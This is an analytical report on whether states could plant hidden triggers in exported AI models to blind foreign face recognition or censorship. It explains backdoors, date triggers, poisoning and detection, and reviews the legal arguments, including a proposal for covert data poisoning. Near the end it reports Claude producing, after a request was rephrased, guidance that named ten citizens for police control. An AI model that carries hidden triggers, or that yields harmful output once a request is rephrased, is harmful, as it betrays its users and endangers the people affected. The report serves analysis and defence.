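# Would a state use a hidden trigger in an exported AI model against another state's surveillance and censorship?

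## What a planted trigger is and where it could act in a surveillance or censorship system

A backdoor in an artificial-intelligence (AI) model is hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into the model and that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a pattern in an image or a date. Researchers have published experiments with backdoors since at least 2017, mostly with intruders, thieves or spies in mind. Governments use AI models to recognise faces in the street and to sort posts online, and some of those models come from abroad. The supplier, meaning the state a model comes from or the firm under its jurisdiction, could plant a trigger that makes the surveillance or censorship fail. The victim would be the adopter, the state that builds the foreign model into its own systems.

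### How a backdoor works

A model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. An inspector can read the instructions in ordinary software. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a model has no such instructions, that it learns its behaviour from patterns in the training data, and that a few poisoned examples can change that behaviour without leaving obvious traces.

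The standard example, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), is an office that has replaced its badge reader with face recognition. Staff come and go as usual, but the system mistakes an intruder who shows the trigger for an employee with access to most rooms. The backdoor is hard to notice because the system remains highly accurate for everyone else. Triggers for such systems can be ordinary things to wear, and *From Detection to Correction* (2025) lists makeup, hats and glasses.

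A defender can guess wearable triggers. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tested a search method on a compromised network. The real trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute-force search. An adopter who thinks to look for such accessories therefore has decent odds of finding the trigger, at least on a similar network.

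A trigger can also be a date, which is harder to guess than a worn object and doesn't require anyone to wear anything. Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small computing units inside a model) could plant a backdoor without any training. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a change of date could then make an AI agent download and run an attacker's code in the middle of a routine task. Microsoft advises comparing the model with its original, unmodified weights. That works against someone who tampers with a model on its way to the customer, but much less against a supplier who planted the trigger before release, because the original weights already contain it and the adopter has no clean copy to compare.

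### Open-weight models, hosted models and retraining

An adopter can download an open-weight model, run it on its own machines and retrain it without further involvement from the supplier. A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a hosted model to a helper whose company controls your dealings with it, and an open-weight model to a helper you can take home. A police force is using a hosted model if it sends each photograph to a foreign company's data centre, and probably an open-weight one if it keeps the model in its own building.

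The supplier of a hosted model has little need for a trigger, because it can watch the queries, refuse some of them, quietly change the model or cut the customer off. A trigger is mainly a way to keep some influence over a model that runs on someone else's computers. But anyone can download an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation of Chinese models in American business, described how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. A trigger meant for one government's cameras would spread the same way into the systems of friendly governments and paying customers, and any of them might discover it by accident.

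Retraining is any further training by the adopter, either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers show the model examples with the right answers, such as posts that censors have marked "delete" or "keep". In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that score well. For instance, raters might compare two summaries of a suspicious post and give the one they prefer a higher score. An adopter retrains a model to fit local faces, slang and taboos, and may erase a trigger by accident. The persistence of an unused trigger is the chance that it still works after a given time or after retraining.

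Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. If 200 photographs show people in the trigger glasses and the system fails to match 180 of them, the rate is 90%. That may be too low to hide a person, because a camera takes many frames and one good match is enough to identify her. If each frame were an independent draw with success rate *p*, her chance of passing *n* frames unmatched would be *pⁿ*. Over twenty frames, that chance is about 12% if *p* is 90% and about 82% if *p* is 99%. Frames of the same face under the same lamp are not independent, so the real chance probably lies between *pⁿ* and *p*. Still, a supplier who wants to hide people needs a far more reliable trigger than one who only wants to make the system useless for a day.

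A state could plant a trigger to make the system miss chosen people, words or events while otherwise working normally (selective blindness), or to make it break down generally at a chosen moment (a timed failure).

### One face in a surveillance system

Suppose a woman on a police watchlist walks past a street camera, and a small detection model finds her face in the frame and cuts it out for matching. Real systems differ in their details. Under selective blindness, the detector would draw a box around every face on the pavement except hers. In a timed failure, it would stop finding any faces, on every camera that runs the model. An operator at the video wall would see a busy street with no boxes and would presumably report the problem.

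The recognition model then turns the cut-out face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person give similar lists. When she wears the trigger glasses, her list resembles a stranger's. In a timed failure, this happens to everyone. Engineers who regularly run a set of known faces through the system would catch the timed failure, but probably not the selective one, since the test faces don't wear the glasses. Adding a second recognition model from another supplier would give them a better chance of catching the selective failure, because the two models would give different results for her. *From Detection to Correction* proposes a related check, which uses a model that handles both pictures and text to look for the trigger itself.

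Software compares her list with those stored in the watchlist and reports a match above some threshold, say 0.60. She might score 0.82 without the glasses and 0.25 with them, so wearing them prevents a match even though nobody has changed the watchlist. A timed failure would cut the city's matches to zero or match half the pedestrians to somebody, and a daily count would show either. One missing match wouldn't show in any count. Other kinds of data could still identify her, though. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes a Chinese platform in Xinjiang that combines camera footage with WiFi data and police checkpoints. There, a phone or an identity card would identify her even with the glasses on.

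When the system matches a face, it normally sends an alert to an officer. If a language model ranks the alerts, a trigger there could push a particular person's alert to the bottom of the list, and a timed failure could hold back all alerts or send out thousands. A supervisor who compared the log of matches with the log of alerts would find the discrepancy. The officer can reject a false alert by comparing the photograph with the person in front of him, but if an alert never arrives, he will miss the person unless he happens to know them by sight. He would notice a timed failure because his phone would either go silent or alert him constantly.

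So the human at the end of the chain is fairly good at catching wrongful matches but bad at catching missing ones. Barez and colleagues go further and list "no human in the loop" as a feature shared by city-scale face recognition and automated takedown systems. That is a sweeping claim about very different systems, but where it holds, even a general breakdown might continue for a while before anyone acted. If the police keep their recordings, they can search them again later with a different model, in which case selective blindness will only have delayed her identification.

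### One post in a censorship system

Suppose a user posts a call to gather in a square. Many systems would first run the post through a keyword filter, a program that looks for words on a banned list. The filter has no learned component in which a trigger could be hidden. For it to be blind to the post, a word would have to be missing from the list, and for it to fail at a set time, the program would have to stop. The censors can check for both problems themselves. The filter also provides a backstop for later steps, because it blocks posts containing banned words however badly the AI model behaves.

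A post that contains no banned word goes to a language-model classifier, which estimates whether it breaks the rules. This classifier is the natural place for a trigger. An innocuous phrase in the post could make it return "harmless" with high confidence. A timed trigger could make it return "harmless" for every post after a certain date, or "forbidden" for every post, which would be just as disruptive but much easier to notice. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers have already put triggers into open-weight models for moderating images. A second classifier from a different supplier could catch the error, but a copy of the same model, retrained under a new name, might well share the trigger.

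Human reviewers usually see the posts with uncertain classifier scores. A post with the trigger phrase would get a clear passing score, so it would never reach their queue. Reviewers would find it only if they also read a random sample of posts that had passed. They would notice a timed failure within a shift, because the queue would empty or overflow. Deletion is a routine database command, so a trigger could act at this stage only if an AI agent issued the command. The agent could skip certain posts or drop every deletion from a given hour, but an audit that compared deletion orders with what was still online would expose this.

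The supplier can hope to reuse a trigger that hides a few people from cameras, because a missed face leaves no public sign. A trigger that gets posts past the censors will probably work well only once, because the censors can see the posts too. Once the trigger phrase has spread widely enough to matter, an official can add it to the keyword filter, which will then catch the posts that the model misses.

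Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that such failures would be mistaken for ordinary model drift and that the attacker could deny responsibility. Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs as the world comes to differ from the training data. His argument seems right for a missed face or a slow decline in accuracy, but it is less plausible if the system fails in every district on the morning of a general strike.

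### Sabotage, triggers and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne sort these attacks by what the attacker puts into the model. Model sabotage makes the model worse in general, for example by making it less intelligent or wasteful of computing power. They think developers can catch sabotage fairly easily by monitoring performance. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and they divide it into three forms. Systematic ideological bias shows up whenever someone asks about politics, so evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly. Basic backdoors activate only when a trigger appears. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. It works towards the attacker's goals on its own initiative and adapts to avoid detection.

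A planted trigger against surveillance or censorship is a basic backdoor. A model with a dormant trigger passes its tests until the trigger activates, whereas sabotage lowers benchmark scores from the start. A timed failure resembles sabotage only while it is happening. The closest example given is a military drone that flies normally until it sees a specific marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage.

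The line between a backdoor and a secret loyalty is less firm. Banerjee and Aarne draw it according to the model's capability rather than the method of attack, because the same poisoned data might produce a simple reflex in a weak model and real scheming in a strong one. In early 2026 they judged that existing models could not yet scheme for a foreign sponsor. A face-recognition model of the kind described above couldn't do so however accurate it was, because it only turns pictures into numbers. A language model that reads posts for a censor is a more plausible candidate. It might let through posts that helped the supplier without needing a trigger phrase, but the supplier would then no longer control when the failure happened.

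Their threat model also differs from the export case. It mostly concerns a foreign state that corrupts somebody else's model by poisoning public data or recruiting an insider. An exporting state can work through the developer, so its poisoned data doesn't have to survive a rival's filters. But when someone finds the trigger, it will be in a product from the state's own industry.

### The missing case

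No public evidence shows that any state has ordered such a trigger. In the blog post *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026), a researcher at the security company Origin, reports looking for a case and finding no sign of a government handing its laboratories a "ready-made backdoor adapter" (an adapter is a small add-on file of extra weights). His search takes up only a few paragraphs and was far from exhaustive, but Origin sells monitoring for this danger, so he had good reason to report a case if he had one. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* similarly said in July 2026 that no solid evidence had established American officials' fear that Chinese models contain backdoors that leak users' data.

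The closest thing to a real incident did not involve a state. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules. Because one person managed this from outside the company, the lack of a known state case is somewhat less reassuring. Outsiders would also find very little evidence of a trigger that had not been used.

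The precedents come from cryptography. The best-known compromised export is the cipher machine of Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that American and West German intelligence secretly owned while it sold rigged devices to foreign governments. Kaplan prefers a later example, a random-number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and that became an official standard in 2006. Anyone who knew the secret number relating two of its constants could predict its output. Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible, documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it was real, and the standards body withdrew the generator in 2014. Kaplan does not consider the account fully confirmed. In 2012, an unknown party replaced one of these constants in Juniper's firewalls and used the weakness for its own purposes. Anyone who leaves a hidden weakness in a product for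 years runs the same risk.

Both precedents let their owners listen secretly for years. When a trigger makes surveillance or censorship fail, the failure is a distinct event, and the adopter may well work out what caused it. The supplier then faces the exposure cost, meaning what it loses in sales, trust and diplomatic standing once somebody finds the trigger or sees it used. A trigger is worth planting only if the gain from one failure exceeds the costs of planting, holding and losing it.

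## A published proposal to poison foreign AI as covert action

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, has made one of the few public arguments for planting triggers in another state's AI. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (June 2025), a post on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog at the US military academy at West Point, he argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data on which its adversaries train their military AI. He wrote in a personal capacity, not for the government.

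### Conti's argument

Conti claims that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. Changing the labels in their training data, or adding examples that plant a backdoor, could make a drone misidentify American vehicles. He expects the adversary to vet its datasets and watch its models for odd behaviour, so he favours small distortions that build up slowly, and he calls a well-hidden backdoor "the ultimate goal". He thinks a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme would be the surest way in, but also the hardest and riskiest.

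Conti bases the operation's legal authority on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. It lets the president order covert action, meaning activity that influences conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must first sign a "finding" and notify Congress. Conti argues that an intelligence agency could lead the operation in peacetime, with technical help from the Pentagon. The law of armed conflict doesn't formally apply in peacetime, but he wants planners to follow its principles by choosing military targets (distinction), avoiding excessive harm to civilians (proportionality) and seeking a concrete military advantage (necessity).

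Conti claims that the main benefit is lost confidence. Commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human decisions, and if they keep using it, it will perform worse. He also thinks that poisoning a model takes few resources and defending against it takes many. There is some evidence that poisoning takes few. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant however large the training set was. But Conti measures none of these effects, and he concedes that poisoning would only make misidentification more likely.

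The argument also contains a tension, because an adversary loses confidence in its AI only if it suspects tampering, and a covert operation is supposed to prevent that suspicion. While the operation stays secret, the attacker benefits only from the AI's worse performance. The wider loss of confidence comes when the operation is discovered, which is also when the attacker faces the consequences of exposure.

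Conti concedes several risks. Adversaries could poison American systems in return, and he thinks the United States is particularly vulnerable because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system harmed civilians, the adversary could blame Washington. Poisoning could also erode trust in AI around the world. He answers that protecting American troops justifies the operation if it has legal authority and ethical oversight. He doesn't estimate how large any of these harms would be.

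### What the covert-action law requires

The U.S. statute *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* covers attempts to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad". A president could therefore approve a trigger in a police camera network under the same authority as one in a drone. This part of Conti's argument applies unchanged to surveillance and censorship.

The procedure would be awkward for an exported model, though. A finding can't approve past actions, so the president would presumably have to sign it before the developer planted the trigger, perhaps years before anyone used it. The finding must specify whether anyone outside the government and its contractors, possibly including the developer, will take a significant part. The president must report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances,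 he can limit the report to eight congressional leaders and any other members of the leadership he chooses. He also needs a written plan for responding to a leak. The Congressional Research Service (2019) confirms that the notification rules also cover cyber capabilities used in covert action.

All of this means more people know about the trigger. Another supplier state might have no such procedure and could then keep the secret among fewer people.

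The statute also prohibits covert action intended to influence American public opinion or media. If American platforms used the same model to moderate posts, a trigger meant for a foreign censor could affect what Americans read. The prohibition depends on intent, so an accidental effect probably wouldn't breach it, but government lawyers would have to consider the question.

Williams (2012) argues that cyber operations blur the legal line between collecting intelligence and covert action, because an intrusion meant for spying is hard to distinguish from one meant for attack. A trigger that makes a system fail is easier to classify. It collects nothing, so the statute's exception for intelligence gathering would hardly apply.

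### Force, coercion and the non-intervention rule

Gary Corn of American University and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University had already considered whether international law would allow the United States to sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. Their 2024 post appeared in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

Corn and Jensen begin with the UN Charter's ban on force, which has exceptions for consent, Security Council authorisation and self-defence. They think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force, so the United States wouldn't need an exception. Many people argue that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially claimed this. A camera network that stops matching faces does less physical damage than Stuxnet did, so the case for calling it force is weaker.

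The rule against intervention is a bigger obstacle. It is customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system (its *domaine réservé*). Corn and Jensen focus on the intended outcome. They argue that poisoning may be coercive if the attacker means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but that a carefully designed operation might stay within the law. They conclude that international law does not rule out such sabotage in itself, and add that they "are not advocating for such actions".

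Much depends on the meaning of coercion, which has no agreed definition. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Prohibition of intervention* (2022) describes two approaches. Under the first, which can be called the compulsion test, the operation must be designed to make the victim state change its behaviour. Under the second, the control test, depriving the state of its ability to govern a reserved matter is enough. If a supplier blinded a city's police cameras for one night and asked for nothing, it would probably break the rule under the control test, but perhaps not under the compulsion test. If the supplier announced that the cameras would stay blind until the government released certain prisoners, it would break the rule under both.

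Governments are split in much the same way. In the Cyber Law Toolkit's collection of national positions, New Zealand lists policing, national security and border control among the matters reserved to the state, and defines coercion as an intention to deprive the state of control over them. Australia also treats loss of control as coercion, while Norway and Italy ask whether the operation compels the state to act differently. Iran's armed forces go further and regard any measure that impedes a state's means of transmitting information as unlawful. The African Union says that a failed attempt at intervention is also unlawful, which might cover a trigger that the adopter's retraining had erased.

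An operation that falls short of intervention may still violate sovereignty. In *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), Corn and Robert Taylor describe the view that sovereignty is a binding rule, which would forbid almost any act that breaks local law in another state's territory without that state's consent. Ossoff (2021), in *Hacking the Domaine Réservé*, notes that Britain and some former American officials reject this view. So Britain could consider a supplier's trigger lawful even if the state that adopted the model considers it unlawful.

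### The reply of January 2026

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, discussed both posts in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), subtitled "Poisoned Wells Before The War". He doesn't dispute Conti's reading of American law. He is concerned that an attacker poisons data in peacetime and the harm appears later, perhaps in a war. The law of armed conflict can regulate the later harm, but it doesn't apply retroactively to the original act. White also thinks poisoning differs from ordinary sabotage because armies and civilians share datasets, so the damage can spread to systems the attacker didn't mean to affect and may then be impossible to remove completely.

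He proposes to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a law-of-war provision that protects people under basic humanitarian principles where no specific rule covers them. He admits that the orthodox view confines the clause to armed conflict and that it wouldn't supply detailed rules in any case. Under the clause, planners would have to consider whether harm to civilians was foreseeable, how essential the affected system was, and whether anyone could control or reverse the damage.

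A trigger in a specialised censorship classifier would be fairly easy to defend, because few people depend on the classifier for anything essential and the adopter can replace it. A date trigger in a general-purpose language model would be much harder to defend, because a health ministry might use the same model to sort emergency calls. In wartime, the supplier might also be legally responsible for such harm. Jonathan Kwik proposes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that responsibility for harm caused by a military AI system should pass to whoever tampered with it, depending on whether they could foresee the harm.

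### From armies to police and censors

Conti's safeguards count against extending his proposal to police and censors. He wants planners to degrade systems tied to military objectives and to avoid those that support civilian infrastructure. A street-camera network or a classifier for social-media posts is normally a civilian system. Letting a protest notice past the censors also gives no one a military advantage in peacetime. An occupying army's face-recognition system might qualify as a target, but a city police force's usually wouldn't.

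The non-intervention rule is also at its strongest here, because internal order is close to the core of what it protects. The UN General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, which Ossoff quotes, forbids intervention in another state's affairs "for any reason whatever". It also forbids states to assist subversive activities aimed at violently overthrowing a government. Helping peaceful protesters avoid arrest is different, but a government that feared for its survival probably wouldn't accept the distinction.

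The best counter-argument comes from human-rights law. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, a state's international obligations determine which matters are reserved to it. If a government has bound itself to respect free expression and privacy, its censorship and surveillance are no longer entirely internal matters. Ireland has said that sovereignty cannot excuse a state's failure to meet its international obligations, and it regrets that some states have used sovereignty to justify surveillance and censorship that compromise human rights. Human Rights Watch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Violates Rights, Escalates Risks to Civilians* (2026) similarly argues that Iran's blanket shutdown is unjustified even in wartime.

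These arguments may show that the censoring state is breaking the law, but not that another state may secretly sabotage its censors. A few writers do argue that outsiders may intervene. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argues that repressive regimes can lose their protection against foreign intervention, and that outsiders may destroy databases used to sort people by ethnicity or belief for an atrocity. C4ISRNET's *The case for humanitarian cyber operations* (2018) also relies on the "responsibility to protect", the principle that outsiders may step in when a state commits atrocities against its own population. Neilsen (2024), in *Algorithms & Atrocities*, defends "cyber humanitarian interventions" against genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. Her proposal would cover a trigger that hid members of a persecuted minority from cameras used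 to round them up, but not one that got an opposition party's posts past the censors.

Wu, in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, criticises current doctrine for leaving room for "paternalistic interference", meaning intervention presented as beneficent. An article in Lawfare argues that states probably could not pass off cyber operations to break an internet blackout as humanitarian relief. Independent organisations normally deliver relief, whereas these operations would probably need a state's military capabilities, and many states would object to them as violations of sovereignty.

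Even open help has run into legal trouble. SpaceX waived subscriber fees for its Starlink satellite terminals in Iran, Lawfare reported. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, found in Iran's favour over Starlink without discussing Iranians' human rights. The board applied only its own regulations, so the finding doesn't settle the wider question. On balance, the non-intervention argument against a trigger seems stronger than the human-rights argument for one when the target is ordinary censorship. The human-rights argument seems to have a real chance only where the targeted system serves mass atrocities.

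In 2015, after the theft of US government personnel records, US intelligence agencies discussed breaching the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. In *Retaliating Against China's Great Firewall*, Segal doubted that this would deter further hacking, because Beijing already believed that Washington was using the internet to undermine it. He expected more Chinese hacking of American targets at best, and at worst serious escalation, because Chinese leaders would treat the attack as a new threat to national security.

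### An insider's poison and a supplier's product

Conti's agents would have to get into the adversary's own training process through a laboratory, a contractor or a data repository. Conti considers this the hardest and most dangerous step, and a supplier can skip it. Corn and Jensen write that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with software containing hidden sabotage code, which eventually caused a major pipeline disaster. This Cold War precedent is closer to the supplier's method, but the account is disputed. Even if it is true, the software was meant for one adversary, whereas a supplier sells or gives the same AI model to everyone.

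This makes it harder to follow Conti's advice that a trigger should work only in clearly defined military situations. A supplier also loses the deniability that makes covert action attractive. An adopter who finds a trigger in an imported model will suspect the supplier first, although Conti claims that poison planted by an insider is "nearly impossible to attribute". The adopter would still have to rule out later tampering by a third party. If it could show that the supplier's government was responsible and that the trigger amounted to unlawful intervention, it could take countermeasures, which Ossoff notes needn't be cyber operations.

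## Which suppliers can reach a repressive state's systems: Russia, China, Iran and Mali

A supplier can use a trigger against surveillance or censorship only if the police or censors run its model, and has reason to only if its own government would gain from the failure. Both conditions may rarely hold at once, because governments prefer to buy sensitive technology from friendly countries. Russia is a good first test, since businesses there use models from both China, a partner, and the United States, an adversary.

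### Chinese models on Russian clouds

The Russian technology company Yandex runs AI Studio, a cloud platform where businesses can use models from several developers. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the platform's tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5%, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI, 7.5%. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* attributes these figures to Yandex representatives. Use of Chinese models on the platform had grown more than fivefold in a year. Industry sources attributed the growth to low prices, better quality and easier payment, since sanctions keep many Western companies from operating in Russia.

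Qwen and DeepSeek, like GPT-OSS, have open weights, so Yandex presumably runs its own copies, and a trigger would be the developers' main remaining way to influence those copies. The Chinese developers have far more of this access, since their models together account for about 35% of the tokens, but American developers have some too.

None of this shows that Russian police or censors use Chinese models. AI Studio serves businesses, and a shop's chatbot could easily use more tokens than a ministry's censorship tool. Estimates of public use have the same limitation. Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at 43% in Russia and 56% in Belarus (Euronews, 2026), and at about 25% in Iran (Republic World, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026), the company estimates AI use from its own telemetry and adjusts for differences between countries. That method can capture what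 ordinary people use, but it provides little evidence of what runs on a police ministry's servers.

### Russia's "sovereign" and "national" models

On 26 July 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first AI law. It applies to general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and creates two classes of model, "sovereign" and "national". According to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a summary by the law firm SL Legal, models in both classes must have a Russian developer, process data in Russian data centres, and comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values".

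The classes differ in what they allow from abroad. A sovereign model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad*. The law firm Denuo said of the draft that reproducibility covered both the training and the initial weights, which would seem to rule out starting from a downloaded Qwen model. A national model may contain foreign components with an open licence, and Denuo named Qwen and DeepSeek as models that businesses already build on. A trigger in Qwen could therefore enter a national model legally.

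Even a sovereign model is open to some outside influence. The Russian government dropped an earlier demand that developers train only on data assembled in Russia by Russian citizens, the science news site T-invariant reported in its *Chronicle of the Persecution of Scientists No. 32* (2026). Poisoned public data could therefore still reach the model. T-invariant also worries about distillation, the training of one model on another's output. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, a model that preferred owls passed this preference to a second model through data that never mentioned owls. The two models had the same architecture, so the result is more worrying for a Russian model built on Qwen than for one with its own design.

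According to T-invariant, Russian AI systems usually combine, or are coming to combine, Chinese chips, an open Chinese model, extra training on Russian text and a filter that blocks politically unwanted output. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) claims that almost all major Russian AI systems are built on foreign models. If so, few existing systems could qualify as sovereign, and the 54% share for Yandex's own models may overstate Russia's independence.

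The draft law would have required two security agencies to certify models used in the public sector and critical infrastructure. T-invariant argued that the certifiers could find a trigger phrase only if they already knew it. That isn't always true of triggers. Raj, Pal and Arora's search often found the worn trigger in a face-recognition network, although a language model has far more possible triggers to search. The law firm Pepeliaev Group reports that the adopted version dropped the provisions on trusted models. The remaining check covers legality and moral values, and a model with a dormant trigger could pass it.

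The government will also list sectors in which only sovereign and national models are allowed. A foreign model already in use in those sectors on 1 March 2027 may stay until 1 September 2032 if its data remain in Russia. Its supplier could keep its access for those five and a half years.

### What Russian police are known to use

The law leaves policing and state security to separate legislation, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia's AI integration in criminal justice* (2026). Russia's "Safe City" cameras use FindFace Security, made by the Russian company NtechLab. About a third of the country's one million surveillance cameras can recognise faces. The Moscow Metro has a separate system called Sfera, which the authorities have used to detain journalists and others. According to Lidings' *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, the new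 law covers only versatile models, so a face-recognition model probably falls outside it anyway.

FindFace, the best-documented part of Russian surveillance, comes from a domestic supplier, NtechLab. However popular Chinese models are with Russian businesses, a trigger in Qwen couldn't affect FindFace unless NtechLab used Qwen somewhere in the product, and there is no public evidence that it does.

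Language models could later give foreign suppliers access to Russia's systems. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, planned an AI assistant that would combine media monitoring with closed databases, but its contractor never delivered a working system, according to *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026). The internet regulator Roskomnadzor planned to spend 2.27 billion roubles on AI-based traffic censorship, according to Ukrinform's *Russia planning to introduce AI-powered internet traffic censorship*. That claim comes from a Ukrainian government body, which has an interest in how Russia is portrayed. Neither plan shows that Russian censorship uses a Chinese model.

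### Chinese police and domestic models

Chinese police documents point mainly to Chinese models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, describe police researchers who want DeepSeek to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds on video. They also report that most police applications are still pilots and that officers mostly use DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. The evidence for the army is somewhat firmer. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that a dozen army tenders seen by Reuters that year indicated use of DeepSeek, and one mentioned Qwen. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws partly on procurement documents to describe the Communist Party's use of language models to automate censorship.

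A few Chinese proposals for surveillance systems include American models. Guizhou Normal University suggested OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" in a system to predict social unrest, according to the China Media Project, which studied Chinese surveillance patents. A private company in Shenzhen proposed using a model from Meta's open-weight Llama family to look for "negative sentiment" on social media. Its patent application mainly concerns natural disasters and city infrastructure, and an application doesn't show that anyone built the system.

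The China Media Project expects local models to win out because they are improving and because Chinese institutions fear leaking data to Western models. Even with a domestic supplier, some Chinese military analysts fear that outsiders could manipulate open-source parts of the DeepSeek ecosystem, Cheung and Lau report.

### Surveillance offices that used Claude

Procurement documents record what an institution buys, but individual offices may use something else. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes surveillance operations it disrupted between January and July. Anthropic chose the cases, outsiders can't check most of its logs, and the company benefits from looking vigilant. But it also admits that its safeguards failed in several cases, which makes the account somewhat more credible.

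In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. A language model in the platform writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters, without requiring a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this stopped only the design work, because the finished platform runs on the service's premises with local models.

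Mali is the clearest case where a trigger could do something a ban couldn't. Anthropic could no longer reach the platform, but the developer of the local model might have planted a trigger in it before release. Anthropic doesn't say whose model it is. If it is a popular open-weight model, its developer may not know that Malian intelligence uses it. A hosted supplier could in theory have its model write a hidden flaw into such a platform's code, and the flaw would survive the ban. That would be ordinary software sabotage, which another programmer might find by reading the code.

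Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran that it linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman, a surveillance database that holds people's identity numbers, beliefs and criminal records. It also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected users' identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but helped with many of the software tools.

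Chinese security offices have used Claude, an American model, in their daily work, although its developer, Anthropic, restricts access from China. A religious-affairs office used it to write dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong. According to Anthropic, the unit had once needed many teams of analysts, but a single office now produced thousands of investigations a month. A city's cyber police also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to query a government surveillance database.

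### Why a hosted supplier can do without a trigger

The Iranian and Chinese cases come close to combining access with motive. The United States fought a war with Iran in 2026 and presumably wanted these offices to fail. But Claude is a hosted model, so Anthropic could read the requests, identify who was making them and close the accounts, without having to guess years in advance which police force would matter.

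These controls don't always work. Claude refused to write one weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. A ban also alerts users that they need another model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some banned or frustrated users had moved to open-source models.

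This gives a hosted supplier some reason to prefer a less visible method. It could leave the account open and return slightly worse answers, which still requires no trigger. The user might notice by asking another model the same questions, and other customers would then wonder whether their own answers had been made worse. Claude Code turned out to contain a hidden check for Chinese users, so covert measures by a hosted supplier have a precedent.

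A government can also openly order a supplier to deny access. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safety rules, but disagreed that this justified a recall. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Access returned on 1 July, according to a separate Atlantic Council article.

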